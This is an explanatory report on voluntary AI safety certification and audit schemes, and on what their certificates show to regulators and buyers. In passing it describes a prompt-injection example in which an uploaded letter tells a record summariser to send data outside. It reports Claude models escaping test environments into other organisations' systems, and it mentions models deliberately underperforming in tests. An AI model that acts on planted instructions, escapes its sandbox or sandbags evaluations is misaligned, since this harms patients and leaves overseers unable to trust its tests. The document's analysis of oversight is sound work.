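# Voluntary AI safety certification shared by several companies, and what it proves to regulators and customers

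## How an AI safety certificate is produced

In AI safety certification, an outside assessor examines an AI company, or something it makes, against a published standard and states the result in writing. When certification is voluntary, the company requests the examination and shows the result to whoever it hopes to reassure. Food producers and makers of aircraft and medical devices have used certificates for decades. CDEI's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), a UK government study of such fields, found that certification was consistently among the last parts of a governance system to mature, after the principles, standards and assessment methods. AI companies are turning to outside auditors before those earlier parts have matured. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that in early December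 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

Suppose a vendor sells hospitals a program that summarises patient records, and shows the same safety certificate to a hospital buyer and an official at a regulator. The buyer has to decide whether the program is safe enough for doctors to use on the wards, and the official has to decide whether the vendor has met a legal duty. Neither of them saw the examination behind the certificate. What they can conclude from it depends on who did the examination, what they examined, which rules they applied and how much access they had. A badge on the vendor's website shows very little of this.

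### Who assesses whom

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard, distinguishes three types of assessment. In a first-party assessment, the supplier assesses itself. The assessment is still first-party if the supplier brings in a consultant who works on its behalf and under its control, so a vendor's "external experts" may not make an assessment independent. If the hospital sends its own engineers to try out the program, that is a second-party assessment, because the hospital has a user's interest in the result. A third-party assessment comes from someone who is independent of the supplier and has no user's interest in the result.

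Regulators don't fit neatly into this scheme. ISO/IEC count those who enforce consumer-protection law as second parties because they represent users, while NIST, the US standards agency, gives government a separate role. Independence also doesn't guarantee impartiality. ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another organisation's control, and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome. An assessor can be independent of the vendor and still want the vendor to pass, if only because it would like next year's contract.

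In ISO/IEC vocabulary, certification is a third party's statement that the thing examined meets the specified requirements, while "attestation" covers any such statement, whoever makes it. Accountants use "attestation" more narrowly, to mean an assessor's signed opinion on whether a company's description of its own controls is accurate. Software buyers will usually encounter this narrower sense. The standard example is the SOC 2 report, which covers how a service company protects its customers' data. Because the opinion is about the company's own description, a buyer needs to read both.

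Accreditation, one level above certification, is a third party's formal recognition that an assessor is competent, impartial and consistent in particular kinds of work. It covers only those kinds of work, so accreditation for auditing data security is no evidence of skill at testing language models.

### The chain and where it breaks

One organisation writes a standard, and a company prepares evidence that it meets that standard. An assessor examines the evidence and issues a certificate, with a scope statement listing the sites, products and risks covered. An accreditation body checks the assessor, and outsiders then rely on the certificate. These roles are deliberately split between different organisations. IAF and ISO's *Expected outcomes for certification to ISO 22000* explains that ISO writes the food safety standard but does not audit or certify anyone. Certification bodies do that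 work, overseen by accreditation bodies, and ISO controls neither.

Problems with a certificate can start with the standard behind it. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), a working group of academics, auditors and companies complained that the drafters of early AI standards had either deliberately left the core meaning of "responsible" development open or defined it in detail that might not match what governments or societies want. The draft of ISO/IEC 42001, now the best-known standard for managing AI, was an example of the open kind. Such a standard sets out how a company should make and carry out decisions, but not whether those decisions should aim at safety, efficiency or profit. The group also found people certifying against documents that weren't written for certification, such as NIST's Risk Management Framework. The requirements in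 a guidance document may be much looser than those in a standard written for pass-or-fail judgments.

The company then gathers evidence for the assessor: policies, logs, minutes and test results. The assessor mostly sees what the company shows. An important case is Delve, a startup that automates compliance paperwork, though the case so far rests on allegations. In *Delve*, a group of anonymous former customers writing as DeepDelver accused the startup of supplying records of board meetings and tests that never happened, and of using audit firms that signed whatever they received. Corporate Compliance Insights reported that, by the group's count, 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports it examined were nearly identical. Delve denies the claims. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), it says that its materials were standard templates and that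 independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions. Templates are common in this business, which weakens near-identical wording as evidence of fraud. But whether or not the accusations are true, Delve's defence exposes a gap, because it holds auditors responsible for opinions that depend on what Delve's software produced. IANS Research warns that the companies that relied on the reports may face the legal exposure.

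An honest assessor with accurate evidence can still learn too little. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments of the leading AI developers rely on public information and public products. When a developer gives an assessor more access, it usually does so under a private contract whose terms outsiders rarely see, and it can influence the timing, scope and publication of the findings. The paper proposes four assurance levels to make these differences clear. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor has checked enough to rule out material deception by the company as well as error. The paper says the upper two levels are not yet feasible, so no company can currently obtain an audit that rules out such deception.

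Measurement is also difficult, and unusually so for AI. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) says it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. A bridge inspector can load a beam to a known weight, but the record-summarising program may give different answers to the same question. It also probably runs on a model that another company trained on data the vendor has never seen. The Schwartz Reisman Institute report notes that the industry has not agreed on who is responsible for which layer, so an assessor may not know whom to ask to verify a claim.

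The choice of assessor matters as much as what the assessor can see. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a firm that agrees to a narrow scope, tests controls it helped to design and writes a favourable report. Desai runs a company that sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who may perform them, but the example is sound regardless.

The scope statement should make clear what the examination did not cover. A vendor may hold a genuine certificate for one product or one office but none for the program a hospital is about to buy. Desai points out that customers can easily mistake limited findings for an endorsement of the whole system. Findings can also go out of date, so certifiers repeat parts of the examination at intervals, which the trade calls surveillance, and can suspend or withdraw a certificate if the holder stops meeting the requirements. Periodic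 checks suit software less well than products that change slowly. Brundage and colleagues expect some audit conclusions about AI systems to become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust the models and the software around them. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, adds that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

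Accreditation exists to catch bad assessors, and accreditation bodies must themselves meet an international standard and sometimes undergo review by their peers, according to ANSI, the American standards institute. ISO/IEC allow that an accreditation body's authority may come from contracts, market acceptance or the owner of the certification scheme rather than from a government, so "accredited" means little until the reader knows who gave the accreditation and what it covers. Accreditation is sometimes missing. The accord that the six AI companies signed with the White House in September 2026 commits them to outside assessment, but Desai notes that it does not define who qualifies to do it, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest.

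Finally, the certificate's reader can make a mistake. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, procurement teams demand a report, receive it and move on. Even when everyone earlier in the chain did careful work, the hospital buyer may misunderstand what the certificate covers.

### Four things a certificate may be about

Many certificates concern **management processes**. They check whether an organisation has assigned responsibility for AI, trained its staff, assessed risks and monitored results. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a voluntary certificate of this kind in 2026 for the responsible use of AI. Its requirements range from governance and data management to staff education. The programme does not certify individual products or tools, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*,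 or judge which uses are appropriate, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. A hospital could hold this certificate and still buy a poor AI summariser, though its monitoring might reveal the problem. The Schwartz Reisman Institute report says that people often mistake management-system certificates for product certificates, which certifiers issue under a different set of rules.

SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001, the main information-security standard, cover **security controls**. The assessor asks who can access the patient records, how the vendor would detect an intrusion and how it would respond. The answers matter to a hospital, but they have almost no bearing on whether the program leaves a drug allergy out of a summary.

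A certificate for **tested behaviour** comes closer to the buyer's worry, because the assessor runs the model, or an agent that acts through it, and records what happens. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that AICPA (the professional body for US accountants) and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company announced a joint offering in October 2026, which they present as the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. It combines a SOC 2 examination with technical tests that the assessor repeats every quarter. These tests cover only a sample of situations, so the buyer is extrapolating unless the sample included something like this hospital's records, with their abbreviations and scanned faxes.

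Finally, an assessor may examine the **conduct of a whole company**, as several plans propose for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Brundage and colleagues argue that testing a model in isolation invites "abstraction errors", in which people mistake a part for the whole. A model can do harm without reaching a customer if it is stolen or used inside the company. So they want auditors to look at computing hardware, security, internal use and how executives make safety decisions. These audits also matter to a hospital ward, because they hold that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model. They add that high-risk settings also need checks on how the system behaves where people use it, because an audit of the developer is not enough.

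### Proof of compliance and proof of safety

The regulator wants evidence that the company complies with a legal duty, while the buyer wants evidence that the product is safe enough for their use. Either claim can be true without the other. A vendor might publish every document the law demands and still sell a program that omits patients' allergies, and a rival with an excellent program might never file the required documents.

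IAF and ISO, the bodies behind the older certificates, warn that certification to ISO 22000, the food-safety standard, does not mean that a producer will never have to recall its food, that anyone has certified the food itself, or that the certifier has verified full compliance with regulations. They add that overseeing compliance remains the authorities' job. Their statement on ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, says that a certificate does not imply a superior product. Food certification has these limits even though the hazards are known and the tests are settled, so it is hard to see why a management certificate for AI should prove more.

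The regulator and the buyer therefore each need a premise that the certificate does not supply. The regulator needs a legal one, because ISO/IEC state that a certificate gives no contractual or legal guarantee by itself, and their vocabulary does not deal with compliance. The regulator must find either a law that gives the standard some force, as European law can through the presumption of conformity, or a close match between the requirements of the standard and those of the statute. The buyer needs a factual premise, that the conditions of the examination resemble those on the ward. The same certificate can therefore be worth more to one of them than to the other. Where the law requires a process, such as a documented risk assessment, a management-system certificate comes fairly close to answering the regulator's question but gives the buyer little information about the program. A certificate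 for tested behaviour may be more useful to the buyer than to the regulator.

### Three positions

People who accept all of this still disagree about what certificates are worth. Supporters of voluntary certification think that a good outside examination provides evidence that a company's own word cannot. Brundage and colleagues expect it to reward careful developers in the market, and *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, says that a voluntary regime could help buyers navigate the market if it were rigorous and independent enough. Sceptics doubt that it will meet those conditions. They hold that the evidence is usually weak, because companies choose the scope and assessors cannot yet measure what matters, and that a weak certificate may be worse than none when it persuades a buyer to stop asking questions. Others agree with much of this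 criticism but would keep certification and put it under public supervision. They often cite FINRA, the industry-run body that polices US brokers under a federal regulator. Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a US-led standards body on similar lines in July 2026. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that by September the three companies were planning one of their own, but leaves open how much of the supervision would be public.

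## What the current schemes examine and what their certificates say

A vendor seeking an AI certificate in late 2026 can choose from several schemes that examine quite different things. The organizations behind them include standards bodies, a startup that sells insurance, a trade association and an engineering consortium.

### ISO/IEC 42001

A joint committee of ISO and IEC, two non-governmental standards organisations in Geneva, published this management-system standard in December 2023. According to the think tank CEPA, it requires a company to assign responsibility, assess risks, monitor results, document its decisions and respond when problems emerge. The company first decides which parts of its business the management system will cover. It assesses the risks of the AI systems in those parts, and separately considers how they could affect individuals and society. It then works through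 an annex of 38 controls, on subjects such as data quality and information for users, and records in a statement of applicability which controls it adopted and why it left out the others.

The vendor whose program summarises patient records might list "summary omits a drug allergy" as a serious risk in its risk assessment, and respond by having a nurse check fifty summaries a month. The ISO auditor would ask who approved this plan and whether the nurse did the checks. If the nurse found allergies missing from two of the fifty, the auditor would check that the company recorded the problem and acted on it. But the standard sets no maximum error rate. A vendor that misses one allergy in 25 and a vendor that misses one in 10,000 could both pass if each manages its errors as required.

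Private certification bodies audit the companies. They normally begin with a company's documents, then interview staff and sample records to see whether practice matches the paperwork. Certificates for management systems usually last three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year.

A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for certifiers, adding to the general rules for anyone who certifies management systems. For instance, it covers what auditors must know about AI. It was published in 2025. Britain's national accreditation service approved its first certifier, the British Standards Institution, only in January 2026, according to CEPA. But Sensiba, a US accounting firm that certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001, dates the first accreditation by ANAB, a US accreditation body, to September 2024, so some early certificates came from certifiers accredited before the final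 text of ISO/IEC 42006 existed. The general rules still applied to those certifiers, and their work may have been good, but the date on a certificate helps show which rules its certifier worked under.

Holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certification include AWS (Amazon's cloud business), Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM. CEPA notes that AWS, Google and Microsoft obtained certification for parts of their AI operations. In 2024, AWS announced a certificate for four cloud services. In 2025, Microsoft announced one for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office work, and IBM announced one for Granite, a family of language models that anyone can download. AWS, Microsoft and IBM can all truthfully advertise "ISO/IEC 42001 certified", although their certificates cover very different products.

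A pass supports only the claim that, at the time of the audit, the company had a management system for the listed activities and that system met the standard. CEPA calls the certificate "AI's first global trust mark" but cautions that it does not guarantee that ChatGPT will answer accurately, that nobody can misuse Claude, or that Gemini is free from bias.

### Reading one scope

A certificate's scope can leave out a lot. When AWS announced its certificate in November 2024, the scope listed only the standard's name and four services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe.

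The first item to read on the certificate is the standard, ISO/IEC 42001:2023, where 2023 is the year of the edition. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for management systems, so the auditor examined a management system, and the rest of the certificate cannot be a statement about an AI system's accuracy.

The certificate's holder is AWS, Amazon's cloud business, so the certificate does not cover the AI used in Amazon's shops and warehouses.

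Of the services in the certificate's scope, Bedrock is the most likely to mislead readers, because it gives customers access to language models from several companies, including Anthropic and Meta. The certificate covers how AWS manages the service. AWS did not train those companies' models and does not run their management systems, so a reader can't treat every model on Bedrock as certified. Amazon Q Business answers employees' questions from their company's own documents, so its answers depend partly on files and permissions that the customer controls. Textract extracts text from scanned pages, and Transcribe turns speech into text. A hospital that feeds faxed referrals into Textract would want to know how often it misreads a handwritten dose, but the scope doesn't include an error rate.

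A full certificate of this kind usually adds the certifier's name, the accreditation body, the dates, the sites and the version number of the statement of applicability. Even with those lines, a reader would still not know:

- which models, or versions of models, were on Bedrock during the audit;
- which of the 38 controls AWS left out, and its reasons (the statement of applicability has them, but companies seldom publish it);
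- which risks AWS found and decided to accept;
- what the auditor found wrong and asked AWS to fix before it passed;
- how often any of the four services makes a mistake;
- whether a product that somebody else builds on these services is safe, or even well managed.

The last gap matters most to the hospital. Suppose the vendor built its summariser on Bedrock and puts AWS's certificate on its own sales page. The certificate is genuine, but it doesn't cover the vendor's staff, instructions to the model or checks on the summaries.

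### SOC 2 and AIUC-1

Software buyers have much longer experience with SOC 2 reports than with ISO/IEC 42001. Comments from the accounting profession, collected by California's privacy regulator, the CPPA, describe a SOC 2 examination as a report on a service organisation's controls relevant to security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. Of these five categories, only security is compulsory.

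The criteria behind these reports may soon change. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the AICPA, the accountants' body, opened a public consultation on them in October. Comments close on 15 January 2027, according to *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026). If the AICPA adopts the changes, a buyer comparing an old report with a new one will first have to check which edition of the criteria each auditor used.

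AIUC-1 is meant to do for AI agents what SOC 2 does for cloud software. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched it in 2025. The security executive Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, counts more than 50 controls in six domains: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. The controls cover risks that SOC 2 leaves out, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. For example, a patient's uploaded letter might contain a line telling the summariser to send the whole record to an outside address.

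To get certified, the vendor picks an agent and an auditor. The auditor collects evidence and writes a report once a year. AIUC runs the technical tests itself, repeats them every quarter between audits, and issues the certificate. It also accredits the auditors, so "accredited" means something different here than under ISO/IEC 42001, where a separate body checks the certifier. Sensiba (2026) announced in November that it had become a fully accredited AIUC-1 assessor; AIUC, which wrote the framework, granted that accreditation. AIUC also sells insurance for certified agents. Critics see a conflict of interest, while its founders reply that the company would bear the losses if it certified bad agents.

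The quarterly tests are the scheme's main advantage over an annual paperwork audit, because an agent can change a lot in a year. But Zeltser finds that documentation alone can satisfy some requirements in the safety and society domains. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer who wants the latest test results has to request them separately. Sensiba says AIUC updates the framework every quarter, which keeps it current but means that two vendors certified six months apart may have met different requirements.

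A harder problem is that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which tools, data and settings belong to it. The hospital's vendor could get a version certified that only reads records, then later sell one that also writes prescriptions into them. Unless the scope statement names the tools, the hospital cannot tell that the certificate does not cover the version it is being sold.

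Certificate holders tend to claim more in their announcements than the audit examined. Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI agents for accounting firms, announced in May that its certificate "validates that Fieldguide's AI agents operate safely in the high-stakes engagement environments" where those firms work. The scheme supports only the narrower claim that particular agents met AIUC-1's controls at the audit and passed a set of tests. "Operate safely" is a claim about every client's environment, now and later, and no test sample could establish it. The announcement also says that the agents meet standards for data protection, attack resistance and similar matters, which is much closer to what the auditor checked.

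*BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that BlackLine, which sells software to finance departments, made a similar announcement in November. BlackLine describes itself as the first agentic financial operations platform to earn the certificate, and Fieldguide describes itself as the first AI platform for audit and advisory work to do so. Because these categories are so narrow, being first in one mostly shows that the scheme is new.

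In the joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC, AIUC-1 certification supplies the technical tests alongside the SOC 2 examination. The combination makes sense in principle, because the accountant who examines the company's controls works under the profession's own rules. Desai calls it a promising step, though the firm she runs, Schellman, was the first auditor that AIUC authorised. A buyer who receives both documents should check that they cover the same system, since the SOC 2 report may cover the vendor's whole cloud service while the AIUC-1 certificate covers one agent running on it. Pairing the documents also does not by itself settle what the vendor may call an agent.

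### UL 3115

Makers of physical products may instead go to UL Solutions, a testing company whose mark appears on many electrical goods. Its document UL 3115 applies to products that contain AI, and the company uses it alongside existing product safety standards. UL Solutions' *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services* explains that the assessor judges whether a product has appropriate safety measures for its intended use and risk profile. The assessment covers robustness, data handling, documentation and human oversight. UL Solutions contrasts this product assessment with ISO/IEC 42001, which applies to the organisation.

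This is closer to what most people imagine "certified safe" means, but it applies only to the "intended use". Assessing a robot vacuum cleaner for homes doesn't show that it is safe in a hospital corridor full of drip stands.

The company also sells Marketing Claim Verification, a service that checks specific claims about an AI product's data privacy, transparency or reproducibility (whether the algorithm gives the same result again). A maker could pay to have one privacy claim verified without putting the product through the safety assessment, so a customer who sees the company's name on a brochure needs to know which service the maker bought.

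### STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry association, has kept a public registry of cloud providers' security practices since 2011. In 2025 it added STAR for AI, which is based on a catalogue of 243 AI control objectives. The registry shows which tier each company has reached.

In the first tier, the company fills in a questionnaire about those controls and publishes its answers. Because this is self-assessment, an entry shows only that the company has made these statements about itself in public. This is still somewhat useful, because a hospital can read the answers before signing a contract, and a customer could later use the public record against a vendor that lied.

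In the second tier, the company combines its completed questionnaire with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which involves a third-party audit. That audit is largely the one already described, with the same limits. The questionnaire gives readers details of individual controls that don't appear on an ISO certificate. A reader who sees only "STAR for AI" on a website has to look up the tier to find out whether the company was audited or only completed a questionnaire.

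### AILuminate

None of these schemes scores the model itself. MLCommons, an engineering consortium known for its speed tests of AI hardware, argues that standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 set essential requirements for procedure and governance but do not specify the measurements needed to show that a model performs within acceptable risk. Its AILuminate benchmark provides one kind of measurement.

The first version, from December 2024, tests a chat model with thousands of prompts in twelve categories of hazard, such as violent crime, suicide and hate. An automated evaluator counts the answers that break the benchmark's rules, and the model receives one of five grades. Most grades compare the model with a reference system built from smaller, openly available models. "Good" means the model broke the rules between half and one and a half times as often as the reference. If the reference failed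 on 2% of prompts, a "Good" model would have failed on between 1% and 3%. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed threshold, which is fewer than one answer in a thousand that breaks the rules.

A "Good" grade supports the claim that a model handled a sample of hazardous prompts about as well as the reference did. It does not measure whether the hospital's summaries leave out allergies, because it covers only replies to hazardous prompts.

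The consortium plans to build on the benchmark with its AILuminate Global Assurance Program, whose backers include KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. The program will offer developers practice tests to use while tuning a model and an official test for verified results. It also aims to summarise the results in a risk label that non-specialists can use in procurement. Google and Microsoft make models that such a label would grade. Keeping the prompts private should stop developers from memorising the answers, but it protects less against tuning a model to do well on this style of question without improving on others.

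MLCommons already invites buyers to refer to AILuminate benchmarks and risk labels when they assess vendors, but in the same announcement it describes the label as something the programme aims to create. Until the label exists, buyers can use only the benchmark grade.

### The White House accord

The outside audits that frontier developers have promised are based on a political agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four chief executives (Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang), OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, who signed for xAI. The White House's later statement names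 SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, where the September reports named xAI. Amazon, Microsoft and IBM, which all hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, did not sign.

The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models commits to four "layers":

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways;
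2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are working;
4. an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from everyone above and sees that the company resolves what they find.

Mascellino connects the clause about hacking to recent disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents.

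The third layer matters most for certification, but its wording is narrow. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the text, under which the auditor is to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", meaning as the company intended. Suppose a developer sets its monitoring to raise an alarm when an agent tries ten times in an hour to log in to an outside system. An auditor who confirms that the alarm goes off at the tenth attempt has confirmed that the control operates as intended. The accord does not clearly make the auditor responsible for judging whether the company should have chosen three attempts instead.

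The September text had no dates, but the administration's AI task force and the six companies agreed on some when they met on 3 December. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. By then they will also announce a process for putting the controls in place, which Stan describes as a roadmap and timeline. They committed to having minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim to" have the board committee meet by that date to review compliance, which is a weaker commitment than the others.

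The auditor arrives a month before the minimum standards are due, and the board may review compliance on the day those standards first exist. An auditor could use January to help decide what to measure, but could hardly have tested a year's operation by the end of the month, so the first board reviews will probably check whether the parts are in place. In December the White House described the auditor's job as "to monitor model safety", which is broader than the accord's description in September. The companies and their auditors will have to settle in their contracts which description applies.

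Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out that the accord names no auditors and is not legally binding. The accord also has no rules on who may act as an auditor. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor's commentary for Federal News Network, calls for such rules. Under the four commitments, the auditor reports its findings to the board committee, but the company does not have to show them to customers or regulators, who could therefore be unable to tell a damning report from a glowing one.

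The White House also did not announce any way to enforce the accord. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the developers' self-policing, while Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start". Under the text, Congress or regulators might eventually turn the measures into law. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which may overlap with the work of the Standards Authority for Frontier AI that three of them are planning. For now the accord produces no certificate. A company that meets every deadline will be able to say in February 2027 that it has an auditor, a set of internal standards and perhaps a board committee that has met.

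### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | Written by | What the assessor examines | Who assesses | When | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | How a company manages AI, for the activities in scope | Private certification body, ideally accredited | Usually a three-year certificate with yearly surveillance | The management system met the standard at the audit |
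| SOC 2 | AICPA | Controls over security and any other categories the company includes | Independent accountant | Usually yearly | The company described its controls fairly and they suited its commitments |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC | One or more AI agents that the vendor chooses | Auditor accredited by AIUC, with AIUC running the tests | Yearly audit, quarterly tests | The named agents met the controls and passed the tests |
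| UL 3115 | UL Solutions | A product that contains AI | UL Solutions | When a maker submits a product | The product has suitable safety measures for its intended use |
| STAR for AI, first tier | Cloud Security Alliance | The company's answers to a questionnaire | The company itself | When the company files or updates its answers | The company has made these statements publicly |
| STAR for AI, second tier | Cloud Security Alliance | The same answers, plus the management system | ISO/IEC 42001 certifier for the management system | Follows the ISO certificate | As for ISO/IEC 42001, with more detail on controls |
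| AILuminate | MLCommons | A model's answers to hazardous prompts | MLCommons, with an automated evaluator | Each time a version of a model takes the test | That version did better or worse than a reference system on these prompts |
| White House accord | The White House and six developers | Whether a developer's controls operate as intended | External auditor that the developer hires | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing | No certificate; findings go to a board committee |

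## The case that voluntary certification gives real evidence

Supporters of certification argue that someone who has a competent outsider's findings knows more about an AI system than someone who has only the company's word, and that a company expecting an outside review will prepare for it. Few of them would say that a pass proves the system safe. Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case. They write about audits of frontier developers, but much of their reasoning also applies to the hospital's vendor.

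Many of the people who make this case sell or buy assurance. Two of the paper's authors work at AIUC, which certifies and insures AI agents, one at UL Solutions, and five at METR and Apollo Research, which test frontier models. Others work at universities, and the paper states that authorship doesn't commit anyone except Brundage, the corresponding author, to every claim in it. Among buyers, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, has described how its member firms use third-party assessments. Auditors gain work if voluntary audits spread, and developers may prefer an auditor they hire to an inspector someone else appoints. Their arguments can still be right, but their forecasts of how well audits will work deserve some suspicion.

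### Why publication is not enough

Brundage and colleagues argue that companies should keep much of the information about how they test and protect their models confidential, rather than publish it all to earn trust. A developer that explained exactly how its safeguards work would help people get round them, and developers already withhold some details of how they think a criminal might use a model to make weapons. Publication would also be little use to most readers. A hospital's procurement officer who received ten thousand pages of test logs would still need an expert to interpret them.

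According to the paper, outsiders will probably learn less and less from public products, because developers may keep some dangerous systems for internal use and more capable models may deliberately underperform in tests. An auditor under a confidentiality agreement can read internal records, interview staff and publish a conclusion without disclosing the underlying material. Companies already give financial auditors access to their records on similar terms.

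This argument shows why an auditor should see more than the public does. It doesn't excuse all the secrecy around current assessments, because some of what developers withhold, such as an evaluator's name, would be useless to a criminal. Brundage and colleagues found that developers' published accounts of new models often omit the outside evaluators' methods, and sometimes the evaluators' names.

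### Careful companies and unchecked claims

Economists use the term "information asymmetry" when sellers know much more than buyers about a product. Suppose two vendors offer hospitals a program that summarises patient records. The first pays nurses to check two thousand summaries before every release, and the second checks twenty. Both advertise "rigorous clinical testing". A hospital that can't tell them apart will probably choose the cheaper program, so the first vendor has paid for tests that win it no customers. After losing a few contracts, it may cut its own checks to twenty summaries.

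A certificate can help the first vendor if it is harder for the second to get. The first already has the nurses' records, so an audit requires little more than the auditor's fee and some staff time. The second would have to start testing properly or risk failing. But if the second can pass by writing a good policy document, the hospital still can't tell the two apart, and both vendors have a fee to recover. The argument therefore depends on the audit being hard to pass without proper testing.

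*The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, by King, Lenox and Terlaak, describes firms using certification to the environmental standard ISO 14001 to reassure business partners who lacked information about them. CEPA sees a similar demand for ISO/IEC 42001 among nervous corporate customers, who want evidence that an outsider has examined how a supplier manages AI. Brundage and colleagues expect developers that pass rigorous audits to have an advantage with governments and regulated industries, and perhaps to get better insurance terms. They cite the product tester Underwriters Laboratories as proof that companies will voluntarily pay for certification if people avoid products that lack it. But if hospitals, for example, buy uncertified programs just as readily, a careful vendor's certificate gives it no advantage with them.

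### One examination for many buyers

If two hundred hospitals are considering the same program, and each needs three weeks of an engineer's time to examine it, together they will spend six hundred weeks on mostly identical work. Many have no suitable engineer. The vendor is unlikely to show two hundred prospective customers its internal records, but it might show one auditor. Even if the audit took thirty weeks, it would save most of that labour and could go deeper than any hospital's own examination. Brundage and colleagues think that shared assessments would be especially useful to organisations with little AI expertise. However, any mistake the auditor made would affect all two hundred hospitals.

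An outside auditor may also notice things that the company's own staff miss or prefer not to raise. Close teams can talk themselves out of doubts, and safety staff may face pressure to approve a product before its launch date. An auditor who works with several developers can also recognise a weakness they have seen elsewhere and recommend a fix that worked. However, a developer may open its records only under a confidentiality agreement, which may prevent the auditor from warning other developers about what they find.

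The Frontier Model Forum's report uses the term "confirmation" for assessments that check the developer's own work. If a developer says that its model falls just short of a dangerous capability, the assessor might rerun the tests behind that claim. It might also ask whether a biology test measures the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge that any good student has. In a "robustness" assessment, the assessor chooses its own methods, which may include trying to break the model's safeguards. The report argues that readers can have more confidence in conclusions when several independent parties reach similar ones using different methods.

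The forum also describes "supplementation", in which outside specialists help the developer design or run its internal tests. This can improve the tests a lot, but because the specialists are then part of the developer's effort, nobody has independently checked the result. A developer that says it "worked with external experts" could mean any of the three approaches, so a reader should find out which.

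Supporters also argue that private schemes can keep up with AI better than legislation can. ISO/IEC 42001 has been available since 2023, while the EU adopted a binding law and then postponed some of its most demanding obligations for high-risk systems until 2027 and 2028. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a London company that makes AI video software, told CEPA that rigid regimes struggle to keep up with the rate of change. "Standards gave us structure around AI-specific risk management, data security, and privacy," Voica said. A company that sells AI has an interest in preferring standards to laws, but in 2024 a vendor that wanted an outside check could get one sooner from a certifier than from most governments.

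Brundage and colleagues add that governments struggle to recruit and keep people who understand the newest models. They also see private auditing as a way to stop one institution from controlling all the oversight, since governments will already regulate AI and use it for national security. Private schemes aren't always quick to update, though. AIUC revises its standard every quarter, but ISO/IEC 42001 is still in its 2023 edition.

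### Faults that outside testers found

The most direct evidence that outside examination improves AI systems comes from two government bodies that companies work with voluntarily, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI says its work with developers is meant to help governments understand the risks of AI and to help developers make their systems more secure.

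OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two weaknesses that the American testers found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for users. The testers first thought that an attacker couldn't exploit these weaknesses, but after more work they built an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day. The testers had seen the product before its launch, but they attacked the released version, so OpenAI was fixing a product that people already used.

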